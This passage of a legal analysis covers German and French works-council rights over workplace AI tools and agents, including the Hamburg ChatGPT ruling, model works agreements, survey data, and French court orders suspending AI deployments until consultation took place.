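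The works council applied for a temporary injunction to stop staff from using ChatGPT and other AI tools, and to make the employer remove the guidelines. It argued that the company had grossly violated the council's co-determination rights. On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected the application (case 24 BVGa 1/24). Schulke and Papke, whose firm, Littler, had obtained the ruling, called it in *Germany* the first decision on whether a works council has a say in the introduction of ChatGPT.

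The court's reasoning on surveillance depended on who had the data. ChatGPT's operator might record what employees typed, but the employer had no access to their private accounts. The browser did record their activity, but a works agreement already covered browsers. According to Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used the tool voluntarily and only through the browser.

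The works council had also relied on section 87(1) no. 1, which covers rules of conduct in the establishment. Under German case law, rules on how employees behave towards each other and the company need the works council's agreement, but instructions on how to do the work do not. The Hamburg court put the ChatGPT guidelines in the second group. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* reports that the court also found no co-determination right over health protection. Employers should be careful about relying on the ruling for every AI policy, since Covington still advises them to seek agreement if they set clear rules on how staff must use AI tools.

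The decision is consistent with the surveillance test, but it gives employers a reason to choose private accounts if they want to avoid negotiating with their works councils. Of the ways to use AI at work, private accounts are among the worst for oversight. The company has no logs, can't control what business information its employees enter, and would struggle to investigate an error.

### Company accounts and AI agents

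The position changes once a company provides the accounts, because an administrator may then be able to see who uses the tool, how often and for what. Südwesttextil, an association of textile employers, accepts in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that no. 6 covers any AI system that could even theoretically be used to monitor employees, so AI at work regularly requires the works council's agreement. It treats the Hamburg case as an exception. Its view is more persuasive because its members would benefit from a narrower rule.

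The Hamburg decision also has limited authority, because it came from a court of first instance ruling on an urgent application and does not bind other courts. CMS's article on IT co-determination notes that the highest court has not ruled on many details of no. 6. For Copilot on company accounts, the safest guide is still the general test that courts have applied to calendars and spreadsheets.

An AI agent would rarely fit the facts of the Hamburg case. To pay the wholesaler's invoices, it needs access to the company's accounts and payment system, which will record both its actions and the clerks' approvals. The clerks also cannot ignore the agent, because it sends them work. Even if a clerk ran a similar agent from a private account, it would need the clerk's company login, and its payments would appear in the company's records under the clerk's name.

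### Withdrawing a system the works council has approved

A works council can delay an agent's introduction more easily than it can get rid of one already in use. Section 77 forbids the council to interfere unilaterally in management, so it cannot switch off an agent itself, even one that performs badly. To have an agent removed, it must rely on its agreement with the employer, a conciliation committee or a court.

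If the employer breaks the agreement, for instance by using approval times in appraisals after promising not to, the works council can ask a court to stop that use. It may also have a case if an update adds surveillance functions that the agreement does not cover. Either way, the employer might be able to keep the agent by removing the offending function.

Either side can normally end the works agreement with three months' notice. Even then, Section 77(6) keeps in force any terms on matters that a conciliation committee can decide, until the two sides reach a new agreement. If the wholesaler's works council gives notice on 1 March, the agreement ends on 1 June, but the agent can continue under the old surveillance rules. The council can then ask for stricter terms and go to the committee if the employer refuses.

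The same provision stops an employer from escaping restrictions on surveillance by giving notice. It doesn't give the same protection to terms the employer accepted voluntarily. If the wholesaler had agreed to human approval for payments above €1,000 in exchange for a quick launch, it could give notice and would normally be free to drop that limit three months later. The rule most relevant to the agent's reliability might therefore lapse while the rules on employee data stayed in force. To prevent this, the works council would need to negotiate a longer notice period or an express promise that the limit will continue.

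The works council also has a right of initiative in matters under section 87, so it can propose rules itself and take them to the conciliation committee. The Federal Labour Court restricted this right for technical devices in 1989, in a case where a works council wanted its employer to introduce a device for recording working time. The court held that no. 6 exists to protect employees from surveillance, so a council cannot use it to demand a surveillance device. It added that an employer does not need the council's consent to remove one. The wholesaler could therefore withdraw its agent without the council's agreement under no. 6, although sections 111 and 112 might apply if doing so caused a major reorganisation.

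A demand to limit surveillance by an existing system fits the purpose of no. 6 much better. Covington notes that a newly elected works council can claim co-determination over AI that the employer introduced before the council existed. A council that has already approved an agent could reasonably ask for new limits if the agent turns out to be more intrusive than expected. But a committee would have little reason to order the employer to withdraw the whole agent if the employer can solve the problem by deleting names from the logs.

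Complaints about the agent's mistakes have a weaker legal basis. The works council can propose improvements to the employer at any time, and if five percent of employees support a colleague's proposal, the council must put it on its agenda within two months. An individual who feels unfairly treated can also complain. If the council and the employer disagree over whether the complaint is justified, the dispute can go to the conciliation committee, unless it concerns a legal entitlement. A clerk blamed for the agent's wrong payments might succeed this way, but one who only thinks the agent wastes the company's money would have no comparable right.

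The works council would do better to give only temporary approval at first. CMS proposes that the employer and works council agree to tolerate an AI system for a fixed period, while a group of experts monitors it and the works council has the right to audit it, and negotiate a permanent agreement only afterwards. CMS says this would let both sides identify risks while the system is in use and build trust in it. It can also strengthen the works council's position. If the agreement clearly states that permission ends after six months and does not continue automatically, the employer has to return with evidence of how the agent has performed. The council can then refuse to renew its consent, but only if it had a veto to begin with.

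### The reform plans of 2026

In the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), announced on 2 July, Germany's governing coalition promised to make it simpler and faster for companies to introduce software, updates and upgrades to technical equipment, "in line with" works councils' co-determination rights. It asked unions and employers to suggest how, possibly through changes to the BetrVG. In its review, CMS noted that the programme contained no specific amendment to no. 6, and said the coalition could have proposed trial periods or faster conciliation for IT updates, for example.

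In September the employers' confederation BDA called for employers to be allowed to act provisionally in urgent cases, without waiting for the works council or a conciliation committee. It argued that slow co-determination delays new equipment and health protection measures, and can lead companies to lose orders and ultimately jobs. The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the employers' demands the next day and said that works councils needed stronger rights, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026). In December, *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that the union confederation DGB and the BDA had agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination.

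The BDA's proposal would remove much of the works council's bargaining power if employers could treat ordinary AI projects as urgent. The wholesaler could launch its agent first and negotiate later, so it would no longer have much reason to offer a payment limit in return for a quick signature. A narrower exception for updates would be easier to defend. It could let companies install security fixes immediately but still require agreement before an update collected new data about employees. Even under present law, no. 6 does not require the works council's consent to an update that makes the agent pay more invoices wrongly but does not change what it records about the clerks.

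## German works agreements on AI: what they say and how common they are

A German works council that can veto an AI system normally uses that power to negotiate a works agreement, which is written and binds the employer. Unions, employers and researchers have published templates, which show what each side hopes to get. Most of these templates are framework agreements. They set general rules for AI and leave particular systems to separate agreements.

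In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, written for the metalworkers' union IG Metall, Grasy collects suggested clauses and warns works councils to adapt them to their own company. *Betriebsvereinbarung Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2025) is a template from bayme vbm, which represents Bavarian metal and electrical employers. Ranft and Wannöffel's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) is a third template, with comments on each clause. They developed it with three companies, but their office belongs jointly to Ruhr University Bochum and IG Metall, so it is not independent of the union.

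None of the clauses mentions AI agents, though an agent would still come under them because they apply to AI systems generally. The employers' template, for example, uses the definition in the EU's AI Act, which covers software with varying degrees of autonomy. But the drafters mostly had chatbots and decision aids in mind, which causes problems once the software acts by itself.

### When the employer may start

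The templates differ most over whether an employer can use a system before the works council has agreed to it. Under Grasy's wording, the employer fills in a profile sheet that describes the system's purpose, the data it processes and the human decision it is meant to support. The employer can begin live use only when both sides have signed. The works council should say within four weeks whether it needs more information, but it has no deadline for giving consent.

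Under the employers' template, by contrast, either side can demand an agreement on a new system, and some systems require one, but the talks "do not hold up" its provisional introduction. The employers' confederation BDA wants parliament to allow something similar in urgent cases. This clause would allow it by contract for every system, and the works council would lose bargaining power in the same way. bayme vbm also suggests alternatives, such as a time-limited pause or referral to a conciliation panel.

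Ranft and Wannöffel have the employer describe each system before buying it, including who will be affected and what could go wrong. An AI commission then examines the description, but it can only make recommendations. It has two members from each side plus the company's data protection officer. If a vote is tied, the commission votes again within 14 days. If it still cannot agree, the matter goes to the works council and management. The works council keeps its legal rights throughout.

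### Approved uses, risk classes and human approval

The employers' template controls configuration mainly through lists of permitted and forbidden tools. Its examples permit Outlook's suggested replies and Office's spelling check, and forbid the public version of ChatGPT. Employees must report any use of a tool that the employer has not approved. Such lists suit software that employees choose for themselves, but for an agent it matters more which company systems it can reach and what it may do there.

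The template's annex for individual systems comes closer to this. It has headings for the system's purposes, limits on its use, the activities that need authorisation, and the people with rights over the system. Most are blank, so a works council could propose a payment limit or an approval step, but the employer could also fill them with generalities.

The other two texts sort systems by risk. Ranft and Wannöffel use four classes, from no risk to uses that EU law forbids. If the commission finds no risk, the framework agreement requires nothing more. If it finds a high risk, the two sides must examine whether the system needs its own agreement. Grasy rates risk by how likely harm is and how severely it would affect employees' pay and prospects, health and personal rights.

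These methods would flag an agent that ranks job applicants but could easily miss one that pays a wholesaler's invoices. If that agent paid the wrong suppliers, the company would lose money, but the risk score would rise only if the clerks were also harmed. The risk classes therefore have the same gap as the veto, although the employer and works council can add financial or customer harm to the criteria.

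All three texts require human checks, but their wording doesn't suit agents well. The employers' guidelines require staff to check every AI-generated result for accuracy and legal problems before passing it on, even to a colleague. The template by Ranft and Wannöffel makes employees the decision-makers, who must confirm the system's results, and the commentary treats all AI as assistance software. Taken literally, this would prohibit an agent from paying even small invoices without approval. A company that wanted such an agent would have to negotiate an exception, and so would at least have to discuss what the agent may do alone.

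Grasy's clause on human control is narrower. It requires people to make final decisions that have legal or economic effects on employees. It would usually not cover a payment to a supplier, though users must still check AI results before using them.

A human check does little good if nobody has time for it, so Ranft and Wannöffel's template obliges the employer to give employees the time and resources to understand the system's output. For overseeing agents, this is probably the most useful sentence in any of the three texts. A clerk who had to approve 400 payments a day could use it to demand a lighter load without first having to prove a health risk. The template also protects employees from liability for damage unless they caused it intentionally.

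### Reviews, inspections and error reports

Grasy proposes that the employer and works council agree on a review interval, based on risk, when they introduce a system. Either side could also demand a review after an incident or suspected misuse. Someone with suitable expertise would carry out each review and present the results to the works council, and the two sides would then agree whether to act.

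The works council could also check at any time whether the employer was keeping to the agreement, and the employer would have to provide someone to show and explain the system's settings. Ranft and Wannöffel include a similar right and require system administrators to answer the council's questions. The employers' template has a heading for the works council's access rights but no content under it. It does suggest continuously evaluating a system's output, especially where the AI has a lot of autonomy in making decisions. This is the closest any of the texts comes to addressing agents.

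None of them expressly promises the works council a log of what a system has done. From the settings, the council could learn that the wholesaler's agent may pay up to €5,000, but not whether it had paid the same invoice twice. A works council that wants this information should name the logs in the agreement.

Employees can report errors, but the works council does not necessarily hear of them. Under Grasy's wording, users can report recurring mistakes to a designated office, which must investigate but has to inform the works council only of false statements about people in the company. Ranft and Wannöffel require immediate correction if an employee's complaint reveals a breach of data protection law, the AI Act or the agreement. That requirement may not cover an error such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

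Their template is much stricter about surveillance. It forbids using AI data to assess or compare individual employees, and it reverses any personnel measure based on information obtained in breach of the agreement. The company may use personal data to correct technical faults and to check compliance with the agreement. The wholesaler could therefore track how fast its clerks approve payments as a team, but it would struggle to justify a report on each clerk.

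### Pilots, updates and withdrawal

A works council's best chance to stop a system comes at the end of a pilot. Grasy proposes pilots with a fixed duration, a limited number of users and criteria agreed beforehand. The employer would then report on the effects on staff, costs and working processes, and would need the works council's final consent before regular use.

Ranft and Wannöffel limit pilots to three months, with one extension of up to three more if both sides agree. Every pilot ends with a joint review, after which the two sides decide whether the existing rules are enough or the system needs its own agreement. The clause does not list abandoning the system as an option, although according to the commentary, the pilot is meant to help the works council decide whether to consent.

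The union's wording is weak on updates. Grasy treats the works council's consent as given if a change does not affect the type or extent of personal data processed about employees. The employer could therefore replace an agent's underlying model or raise its payment limit tenfold without new talks. The works council could ask which version was running, but only to check it after the change.

The employers' template is stronger on this point. It requires a new agreement if an update fundamentally changes anything that the existing agreement regulates. For example, an update that removed a payment limit set in the agreement would reopen negotiations, but the employer could still install it provisionally during the talks. Ranft and Wannöffel add a requirement that the company's contracts with AI suppliers provide for complete documentation of all changes and updates.

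No clause in the three texts gives employees or the works council the right to pause a system already in regular use. A works council that wanted such a clause would have to draft it. The clause could, for example, require the employer to suspend an agent after a set number of wrong payments until both sides had reviewed the cause.

The templates do help preserve what the works council has won. In all three frameworks, the rules continue to apply after notice, and Grasy recommends stating that this covers the whole agreement. With that wording, even a payment limit the employer had accepted voluntarily would stay in force until the two sides agreed on something else.

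### Deutsche Telekom's joint board

Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone company, is an example of how a large employer can organise this work. Ranft and Wannöffel describe its system, drawing on earlier research and interviews with its works councils. The system began at the group's customer service company, where a joint "Digi-Board" of management and works council representatives assessed new digital technology. In 2020 the two sides extended the board's remit to AI.

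In October 2022 the group's management and its group-wide works council signed an AI manifesto. It set common goals, entitled employees and works council members to training, and provided for a joint committee to classify systems by their risk to employees. The manifesto treats AI as software that can change while in use, so the two sides do not regard their first assessment of a system as final.

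Management first informs the works council that it plans to introduce a new system. The works council then helps to write a profile of the system, which records what the examination found and whether anyone needs to act. Systems at the lowest risk level usually need nothing further, and the group's existing IT agreement applies to them. For systems at higher levels, management and the works council typically renegotiate parts of that agreement. They do not draft a new agreement for every tool because that had become too slow.

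The board meets every four weeks. It can approve or reject the introduction of an AI system and reassess one already in use. It has more power than the commission in the Bochum template, which only advises. If the discussions reveal risks to employees, the works council can still use its statutory rights. Management has to disclose its digital plans in advance, so the works council can object before a project is final.

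The account shows that regular joint review is workable in a company with experienced representatives and a long tradition of negotiation. Ranft and Wannöffel acknowledge that many smaller firms lack the time, staff and expertise to copy it. The account omits the number of systems the board has rejected or changed, gives no example of an error the board caught, and does not follow any single system from first demonstration to full use.

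For those firms they propose a series of workshops. Management and the works council first learn the basics and choose one AI application for a pilot, such as software that looks for cracks in X-ray images of components. They then work out what the application would change and which existing rules cover it, and negotiate any rules that are missing. The three companies that worked on the template were a precision casting firm, a machinery manufacturer and an IT service provider. The workshops held so far have led to AI agreements, but there is no report yet on how well these work.

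### How many workplaces have an AI agreement

The best figures come from *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), a survey by the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research centre that studies digital society. In 2025, interviewers telephoned managers at 440 workplaces and works council members, usually the chair, at 233 of them. The first round, in 2024, covered 385 workplaces and included 224 works council interviews, and 160 workplaces took part in both rounds.

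The share of works councils reporting an agreement specifically on AI rose from 2 percent (four workplaces) in 2024 to 13 percent (31 workplaces) in 2025. Agreements on IT systems that also cover AI were more common, and the share reporting them rose from 25 to 37 percent. Among workplaces surveyed in both years, the number with an agreement specifically on AI rose from two to 12, so a change in the sample does not fully explain the increase.

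These figures come from workplaces where AI agreements are more likely than in the German economy as a whole. Every workplace in the survey had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the sample over-represented larger workplaces and industries likely to use AI. Only about seven percent of all German establishments have a works council, so even if 13 percent of all works councils had an AI agreement, fewer than one in a hundred establishments would be covered. The share of employees covered would be higher.

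Employers that have a works council also do not always involve it in decisions about new technology. About 53 percent of the works councils said management always or regularly included them when introducing new technology, about 45 percent when overseeing its use, and only 35 to 40 percent when planning it (the study's text and chart differ slightly). The questions were about new technology in general, so involvement in AI projects could be higher or lower. The low figure for planning matters because employers choose an agent's tasks and permissions at that stage, when German law already requires them to consult the works council.

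Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two kinds of co-determination. In about half of the workplaces, management routinely involves the works council. In the other half, works councils repeatedly have to fight for rights the law already gives them, and they argue with management over outside experts, performance monitoring, data and the length of pilots. Both kinds exist in every industry surveyed.

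Among works councils in workplaces that use AI, the share receiving enough information from management to understand the systems rose from 25 to 37 percent, and the share with enough training rose from 42 to 57 percent. But the share with enough advice from outside experts fell from 47 to 33 percent. The researchers suspect that works councils now need more specialised help as companies introduce more systems.

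Only 17 percent of works councils had used their right to an AI expert at the employer's expense, almost the same as a year earlier. One obstacle may be disagreement over what counts as AI. Works councils reported such disputes with management in 28 percent of cases, up from 22 percent. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that cost may be one reason, since calling a system AI can oblige the employer to pay for an expert. Grasy would let the works council make the final decision in these disputes, though he admits that not every employer will accept this.

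### Whether agreements improve oversight

No data yet show that works agreements make AI systems safer or easier to correct. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack counted agreements but did not examine their contents. They also did not compare error rates, the quality of human checks or the speed of corrections between workplaces with and without an agreement.

The survey found links between involving the works council, involving employees and employees' acceptance of AI. Ranft and Wannöffel cite these links in support of their case for cooperation. But good management could explain them, as it could in the OECD's surveys. Acceptance is also a poor measure of oversight, because employees who trust an agent may check its work less carefully than those who dislike it.

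There is still a good practical argument for agreements. Without a clause that lets the works council demand a review after an incident, there might be no occasion to discuss errors. This is how the clause should work in theory, but it still has to be tested. Researchers could compare how long similar agents keep making a known mistake in companies with and without a right to demand reviews.

Some employers in the survey had abandoned AI after a pilot, most often in IT (40 workplaces), human resources (21) and purchasing (15). Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute this to exaggerated expectations and benefits that did not appear. The survey does not show how often works council objections contributed to these decisions, or whether any employer withdrew a system because employees found errors in it.

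### Whether agreements cause delay

The evidence is equally thin for the complaint by the BDA and CMS that co-determination delays technology projects. The Weizenbaum survey did not measure how long any delays lasted. Among managers in AI-using workplaces, 60 percent called data protection a challenge in introducing AI, and 50 percent said the same of recruiting qualified staff. The survey's list of difficulties did not include negotiating with the works council, so the survey cannot show how that compares.

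Works councils have not stopped companies from adopting AI. The share of surveyed workplaces with at least one AI application in regular use rose from 50 to 62 percent in a year, and another 12 percent had pilots. Growth was slower in several areas among the workplaces surveyed twice. Adoption might have been faster without works councils, but finding out would require a comparison with similar companies that have none.

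The templates give some idea of how long the steps might take. The employers' conciliation panel has a month to meet and another month to find a solution before either side can turn to a conciliation committee. A pilot under the Bochum template can last six months, but the company is already using the system by then, so not all six months count as delay. Grasy's wording carries the greatest risk of a long wait because it sets no deadline for consent.

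Employers can also cause delays. Under that wording, the works council cannot consent until the employer has completed the profile sheet. In the survey, only 37 percent of works councils said management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use.

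## French court orders suspending AI tools until works councils are consulted

A French employer must ask its works council, the comité social et économique (CSE), for an opinion before deciding to introduce an AI tool. The CSE cannot veto the tool, as German works councils sometimes can, and the employer can go ahead even if the opinion is hostile. Since February 2025, judges have ordered several companies that skipped the consultation, or did not wait for it to finish, to suspend AI tools until it was complete.

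### Consultation before the decision

Article L. 2312-8 of the Labour Code requires an employer to inform and consult the works council on how it organises, manages and runs the business. These subjects include the size of the workforce, working conditions, training, "the introduction of new technologies", and any major change to working conditions or to health and safety. The duty applies in companies with at least 50 employees, according to the law firm Flichy Grangé in *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). A French wholesaler that used an AI agent to pay its invoices would be introducing a new technology and probably changing its clerks' working conditions.

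Article L. 2312-38 requires the employer to consult the council before deciding to use any technique that makes it possible to check employees' activity. An agent that records which clerk approved a payment, and how quickly, could easily qualify. For software that automates personnel management, such as a program that ranks staff for promotion, the article requires only that the employer inform the council about the software and any later changes to it.

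The employer must consult before making its decision. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris summarised how courts apply this rule in its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025). An employer must consult before its management commits the company to a plan firm enough to affect how the business runs, even if the details are still open. If a complex project involves decisions at several stages, the employer must consult before each decision. By contrast, Australia's standard duty to consult on major change begins only after the employer has made a definite decision.

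Article L. 2312-15 entitles the works council to precise written information, enough time to study it, and a reasoned reply to its comments. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) quotes the article in full. If information is missing, the council can ask a judge to order the employer to supply it. This request does not extend the council's deadline for giving its opinion, though the judge may extend it if the council has particular difficulty getting the information it needs. The employer must then explain, with reasons, what it did in response to the council's opinion.

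Under the Labour Code, the council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If the council gives no opinion by then, the law treats it as having been consulted, so it cannot block a project by staying silent.

The council may appoint an authorised expert when the employer introduces new technology or plans a major change to working conditions. The employer can challenge the appointment in court and may win if the council made it too early. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), a ruling by France's highest civil court, concerned nine planned redundancies at Konbini, a digital media company. The works council wanted an expert to study how the remaining journalists would cope. The court upheld the cancellation of the appointment because the plan was still preliminary, with no new organisation for an expert to examine. The case did not involve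 AI, but a council that appoints an expert when a manager first mentions AI agents could lose for the same reason.

When an employer fails to consult its works council, the council can apply to the juge des référés, a judge who hears urgent applications. If the breach is obvious, the judge can order the employer to consult, suspend the project until it does, and impose a penalty for each day of delay. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* warns that the employer may also commit the criminal offence of obstructing the council. An urgent order is provisional and binds only the parties, so other judges may decide differently.

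### A pilot that counted as deployment

The first of these AI cases began in January 2024, when a company told its works council that it planned to introduce several AI applications. A copy of the order posted on a personal page, Clawdey's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company*, names the employer as the insurer MetLife Europe. The council asked for a consultation, but the company thought it only had to inform the council. According to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, the council sued in June, the company opened a consultation in September, and the council returned to court in November because staff were already using the tools.

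The company replied that it was only testing the tools. On 14 February 2025 the Nanterre court rejected this defence and called the pilot "a first implementation" of the tools. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the pilot had lasted several months and had at least partly involved all the employees concerned. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, set a penalty of €1,000 a day for breaches, and awarded the works council €5,000 in provisional damages.

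The company also argued that there was no reason left to wait, because the two-month consultation had already ended with a negative opinion. The judge answered that the consultation was still running when the council applied to the court. An employer therefore cannot defeat a council's application just by letting the consultation deadline pass while the case is pending.

Not every trial requires consultation. In an article republished by Lexplicite, Maïté Ollivier, a lawyer at CMS, distinguishes tests that help an employer decide whether to adopt a system, or which one, from the first stage of introducing a system it has already chosen. The Paris court had drawn the same distinction in January 2024. An employer was testing a platform on which staff recorded how long they spent on each task, and these times could be compared with a standard time. The court found that the employer should have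 consulted first, even though the trial was temporary, because it had already decided to introduce a new system of this kind.

The French wholesaler could reasonably say it was running a test if three clerks compared two agents on last year's invoices and it had not yet decided whether to buy either. If it ran its chosen agent on every live invoice for six months, it would be deploying the agent, even if it called this a pilot.

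### Infopro Digital and the tools for journalists

On 15 July 2025 the court in Créteil, near Paris, ruled against Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, two subsidiaries of the trade press publisher Infopro Digital. Their magazines include the industry title *L'Usine nouvelle* and the construction title *Le Moniteur*. The companies had given employees generative AI tools that could transcribe recordings, draft articles from the transcripts, summarise texts and polish articles.

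The works councils had been asking for months to be consulted. According to the staff representatives' account in *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative à Gisi*, published by the journalists' union SNJ, management answered that generative AI was not a new technology and was unlikely to affect jobs or the organisation of work. The judge found it beyond serious dispute that AI is a new technology and that its deployment in the press is likely to affect working conditions.

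CMS's *L'IA suspendue* calls this the first time a French judge expressly treated an AI tool as a "new technology" under article L. 2312-8. The firm, which advises employers, stresses that the judge also considered how the tools affected journalists' work. On its reading, a company in another industry would need to examine its own tools' effects before concluding that it had to consult.

The court suspended use of the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day. It also awarded each works council €5,000 in damages. It refused to suspend the working groups where the company was discussing AI, so management could keep planning.

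### France Télévisions: one tool suspended, one left running

The central works council of France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, challenged two AI tools. On 2 September 2025, the Paris court suspended the rollout of one but not the other.

MedIAGen was a secure platform that gave staff access to generative AI products already on the market. Staff could also build "assistants" to automate everyday tasks, which makes it closer to an AI agent than an ordinary chatbot is. About 800 people had used it since spring 2024, and the broadcaster wanted to offer it to everyone. The broadcaster argued that MedIAGen was optional and only a gateway to tools that employees were already using on their own.

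The judge disagreed. Before 2018, the law required consultation only on important technology projects likely to affect matters such as jobs, pay or working conditions. The current article refers only to introducing new technologies, so the project need not be important, and it is enough that the technology may affect workers. The judge noted that AI could save employees time but also intensify their work or reduce their autonomy. The broadcaster's own documents described MedIAGen as a way to improve efficiency and included plans for special training for its users. Nobody had consulted the council in 2024, so the extension to all staff still counted as part of the first introduction.

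Raiponse was a chatbot that answered simple questions about human resources, and the works council had given an opinion on its first version in 2022. The second version, launched in March 2025, used a large language model to generate fuller answers on more topics. The council worried that a wrong interpretation might lead employees to give up their rights. The judge replied that the old version had also made mistakes, and that only about 85 percent of its answers were correct. The judge ruled that the employer did not have to consult again because the council had not shown that the new version added functions likely to affect workers.

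This part of the ruling is a problem for anyone who wants to use consultation law to oversee AI agents. How a chatbot composes its answers affects the kinds of mistakes it makes, even if the overall error rate stays the same. But the judge ruled on the evidence before the court, and a council that could show a new model had doubled complaints to the human resources team would have a better case.

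The court gave France Télévisions 15 days to begin consulting on MedIAGen and ordered it to suspend deployment until it had validly done so. Each order carried a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months. Citing the EU directive on informing and consulting employees, the judge considered suspension appropriate because the council's opinion could still improve the final decision. It is not entirely clear whether the suspension covers the 800 existing users, since "deployment" might mean only the extension to other staff, whereas the Créteil court had more clearly suspended "use".

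The council had also asked for a long list of documents, including the supplier contracts, the tool's known limits, its degree of autonomy and the measures for human control. A council would need these documents to discuss how an agent is configured and monitored. The judge refused to order their disclosure because the consultation had not yet begun. The council first had to wait for whatever the employer chose to provide, and could then go back to court for anything missing.

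### CS Group: similar software with wider use

CS Group, a French software and information systems company with 2,241 employees, used a program called Whoz in two of its business units. Employees entered their skills, and Whoz helped turn them into CVs. The licence was due to expire on 7 November 2025, and management chose Cornerstone Skills and Napta to replace Whoz.

Management presented the change to the central works council on 17 September as information only. The council immediately asked for a consultation, an expert and a pause. The company refused to consult, so the council took it to the Nanterre court. The company held back the new software while it waited for the ruling.

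The company argued that it was introducing nothing new. It said that Whoz already used AI to suggest skills, search for synonyms and help write CVs, that the replacements would continue these functions, and that staff would remain free to use them or not. The council replied that the new products' AI was far more powerful and would affect careers, training and possibly pay. It relied on the capabilities that the suppliers advertised on their websites.

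The judge mostly agreed with the company about the technology. Screenshots showed that an "AI agent" already powered several functions in Whoz, including the search for skills. The order doesn't suggest that this feature carried out tasks by itself, so it was probably not an agent in the fuller sense. A list of the functions CS Group was activating indicated that they did not substantially exceed those of Whoz. The judge gave this list limited weight for Cornerstone Skills because it came from Napta's supplier.

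The company nevertheless lost, largely because of what its managers had said at the September meeting. According to the minutes, they said that team managers would encourage people to use the software and that its adoption would be "inevitable". They did not describe it as optional. Whoz had covered two business units, but the new programs would affect every employee. Managers would also use the data to choose people for projects, plan their training, and carry out annual appraisals. Management confirmed at the meeting that it had not used Whoz in individual appraisals.

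In its ruling of 29 January 2026, the court concluded that the company was introducing new technologies that affected working conditions, and that it had obviously breached article L. 2312-8 by failing to consult the works council. It ordered CS Group to open a consultation and to suspend the two programs until the council had been heard. Each order carried a penalty of €500 a day, starting one month after the ruling was formally served and running for at most 90 days, so the company risked up to €90,000 in total. The council had asked for €1,000 a day.

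The judge declined to enforce the council's appointment of an expert or its requests for documents, because these belonged in a different court procedure. As at France Télévisions, the council won the right to be consulted but had not yet obtained the information that would make the consultation useful.

CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* criticises the reasoning because it lets a council demand consultation on new technology when no technology is new. That is a fair objection to the judge's use of the term "new technology", but the result is easier to defend. The same statutory article also requires consultation on working conditions, and using skills data in everyone's appraisal plainly affects those. The council had also relied on the article about surveillance.

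### AI agents that grow after launch

The CS Group ruling matters for AI agents because employers often introduce them in one team and extend them later. Suppose the wholesaler first uses its agent with four clerks in Lyon, then a year later extends it to all its branches, and managers start using approval times in appraisals. The software and its permissions may be unchanged, but the works council could cite CS Group to argue that the employer must consult it before the extension. The rule that each stage of a complex project needs its own consultation would support this argument even if the council had already given an opinion on Lyon.

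The outcome is less clear if the wholesaler changes only one of these things. The Nanterre judge relied on both the larger number of users and the new use of their data, and did not decide whether either alone would have been enough.

Neither factor concerns what the agent is allowed to do. If the wholesaler raises the agent's payment limit from €500 to €5,000, the same clerks work with it and managers learn nothing more about them. The employer could cite the Raiponse ruling and argue that the change only makes an existing tool more capable. The council would have to show that larger payments had changed the clerks' work, for example because recovering a wrong payment now took days instead of an hour. Under French law, an agent's spread through a company is therefore more likely to require consultation than an increase in its powers.

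The case also shows how useful the minutes of an early meeting can be. A works council can ask whether staff may refuse to use an agent, which teams will get it next, and whether its records will appear in appraisals. Honest answers from managers may establish that the company has a duty to consult. After CS Group, some managers will probably answer more carefully, but a company that promises voluntary use will find it awkward to make the agent compulsory later without consulting.

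### The Copilot trial

On 10 February 2026, twelve days after the CS Group ruling, the Paris court reached the opposite result in a case about Microsoft's Copilot 365. The employer had offered the tool to volunteers in a four-month trial, with training. The works council appointed an expert, arguing that the project was a major change to working conditions or health and safety, but the court annulled the appointment.

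CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* explains that the court had two reasons for not requiring consultation, either of which would have been enough. First, the trial was short and voluntary, and the employer had not yet decided to deploy Copilot. Second, the council had not shown a significant effect on employees. Copilot was not meant for particular tasks or jobs and did not change how the company organised work. The court considered the fears of deskilling, job losses and more intense work hypothetical, and said that higher productivity is not in itself a health risk.

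The court's treatment of the four-month trial with volunteers is consistent with the earlier Nanterre ruling. Such a trial can help an employer decide whether it wants a tool, whereas at MetLife all the employees concerned were already using the tools. CMS accepts that a council could demand consultation if a trial went on so long that the employer presented the council with a finished decision.

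The finding on effects is harder to reconcile with the France Télévisions order. Part of the difference is legal. The Copilot council had to show that the change was major because that was the ground it relied on, while the France Télévisions council also relied on the introduction of new technologies, which doesn't require a major change. CMS thinks the Copilot council would have lost on that ground too, because it could not point to any foreseeable effect on workers. But MedIAGen was also optional, and the judge in that case required consultation while accepting that the tool's precise effects were still unknown. Judges appear to disagree about how much evidence of an effect a council needs.

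An employer would find it harder to rely on the Copilot ruling for an agent that assigns work. A clerk can ignore an assistant that offers to summarise an email. But if three managers volunteer to try an agent that sends doubtful invoices to the accounts department, the clerks there receive those invoices without having volunteered.

### The Paris Court of Appeal

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered an unnamed specialist media company to suspend its AI tools until it had consulted its works council. Flichy Grangé reports that the company had regulated the use of general tools such as ChatGPT through its IT policy. It had also put its own editorial assistant on the intranet, where staff could use it to transcribe recordings, correct or rephrase texts, and get headline suggestions.

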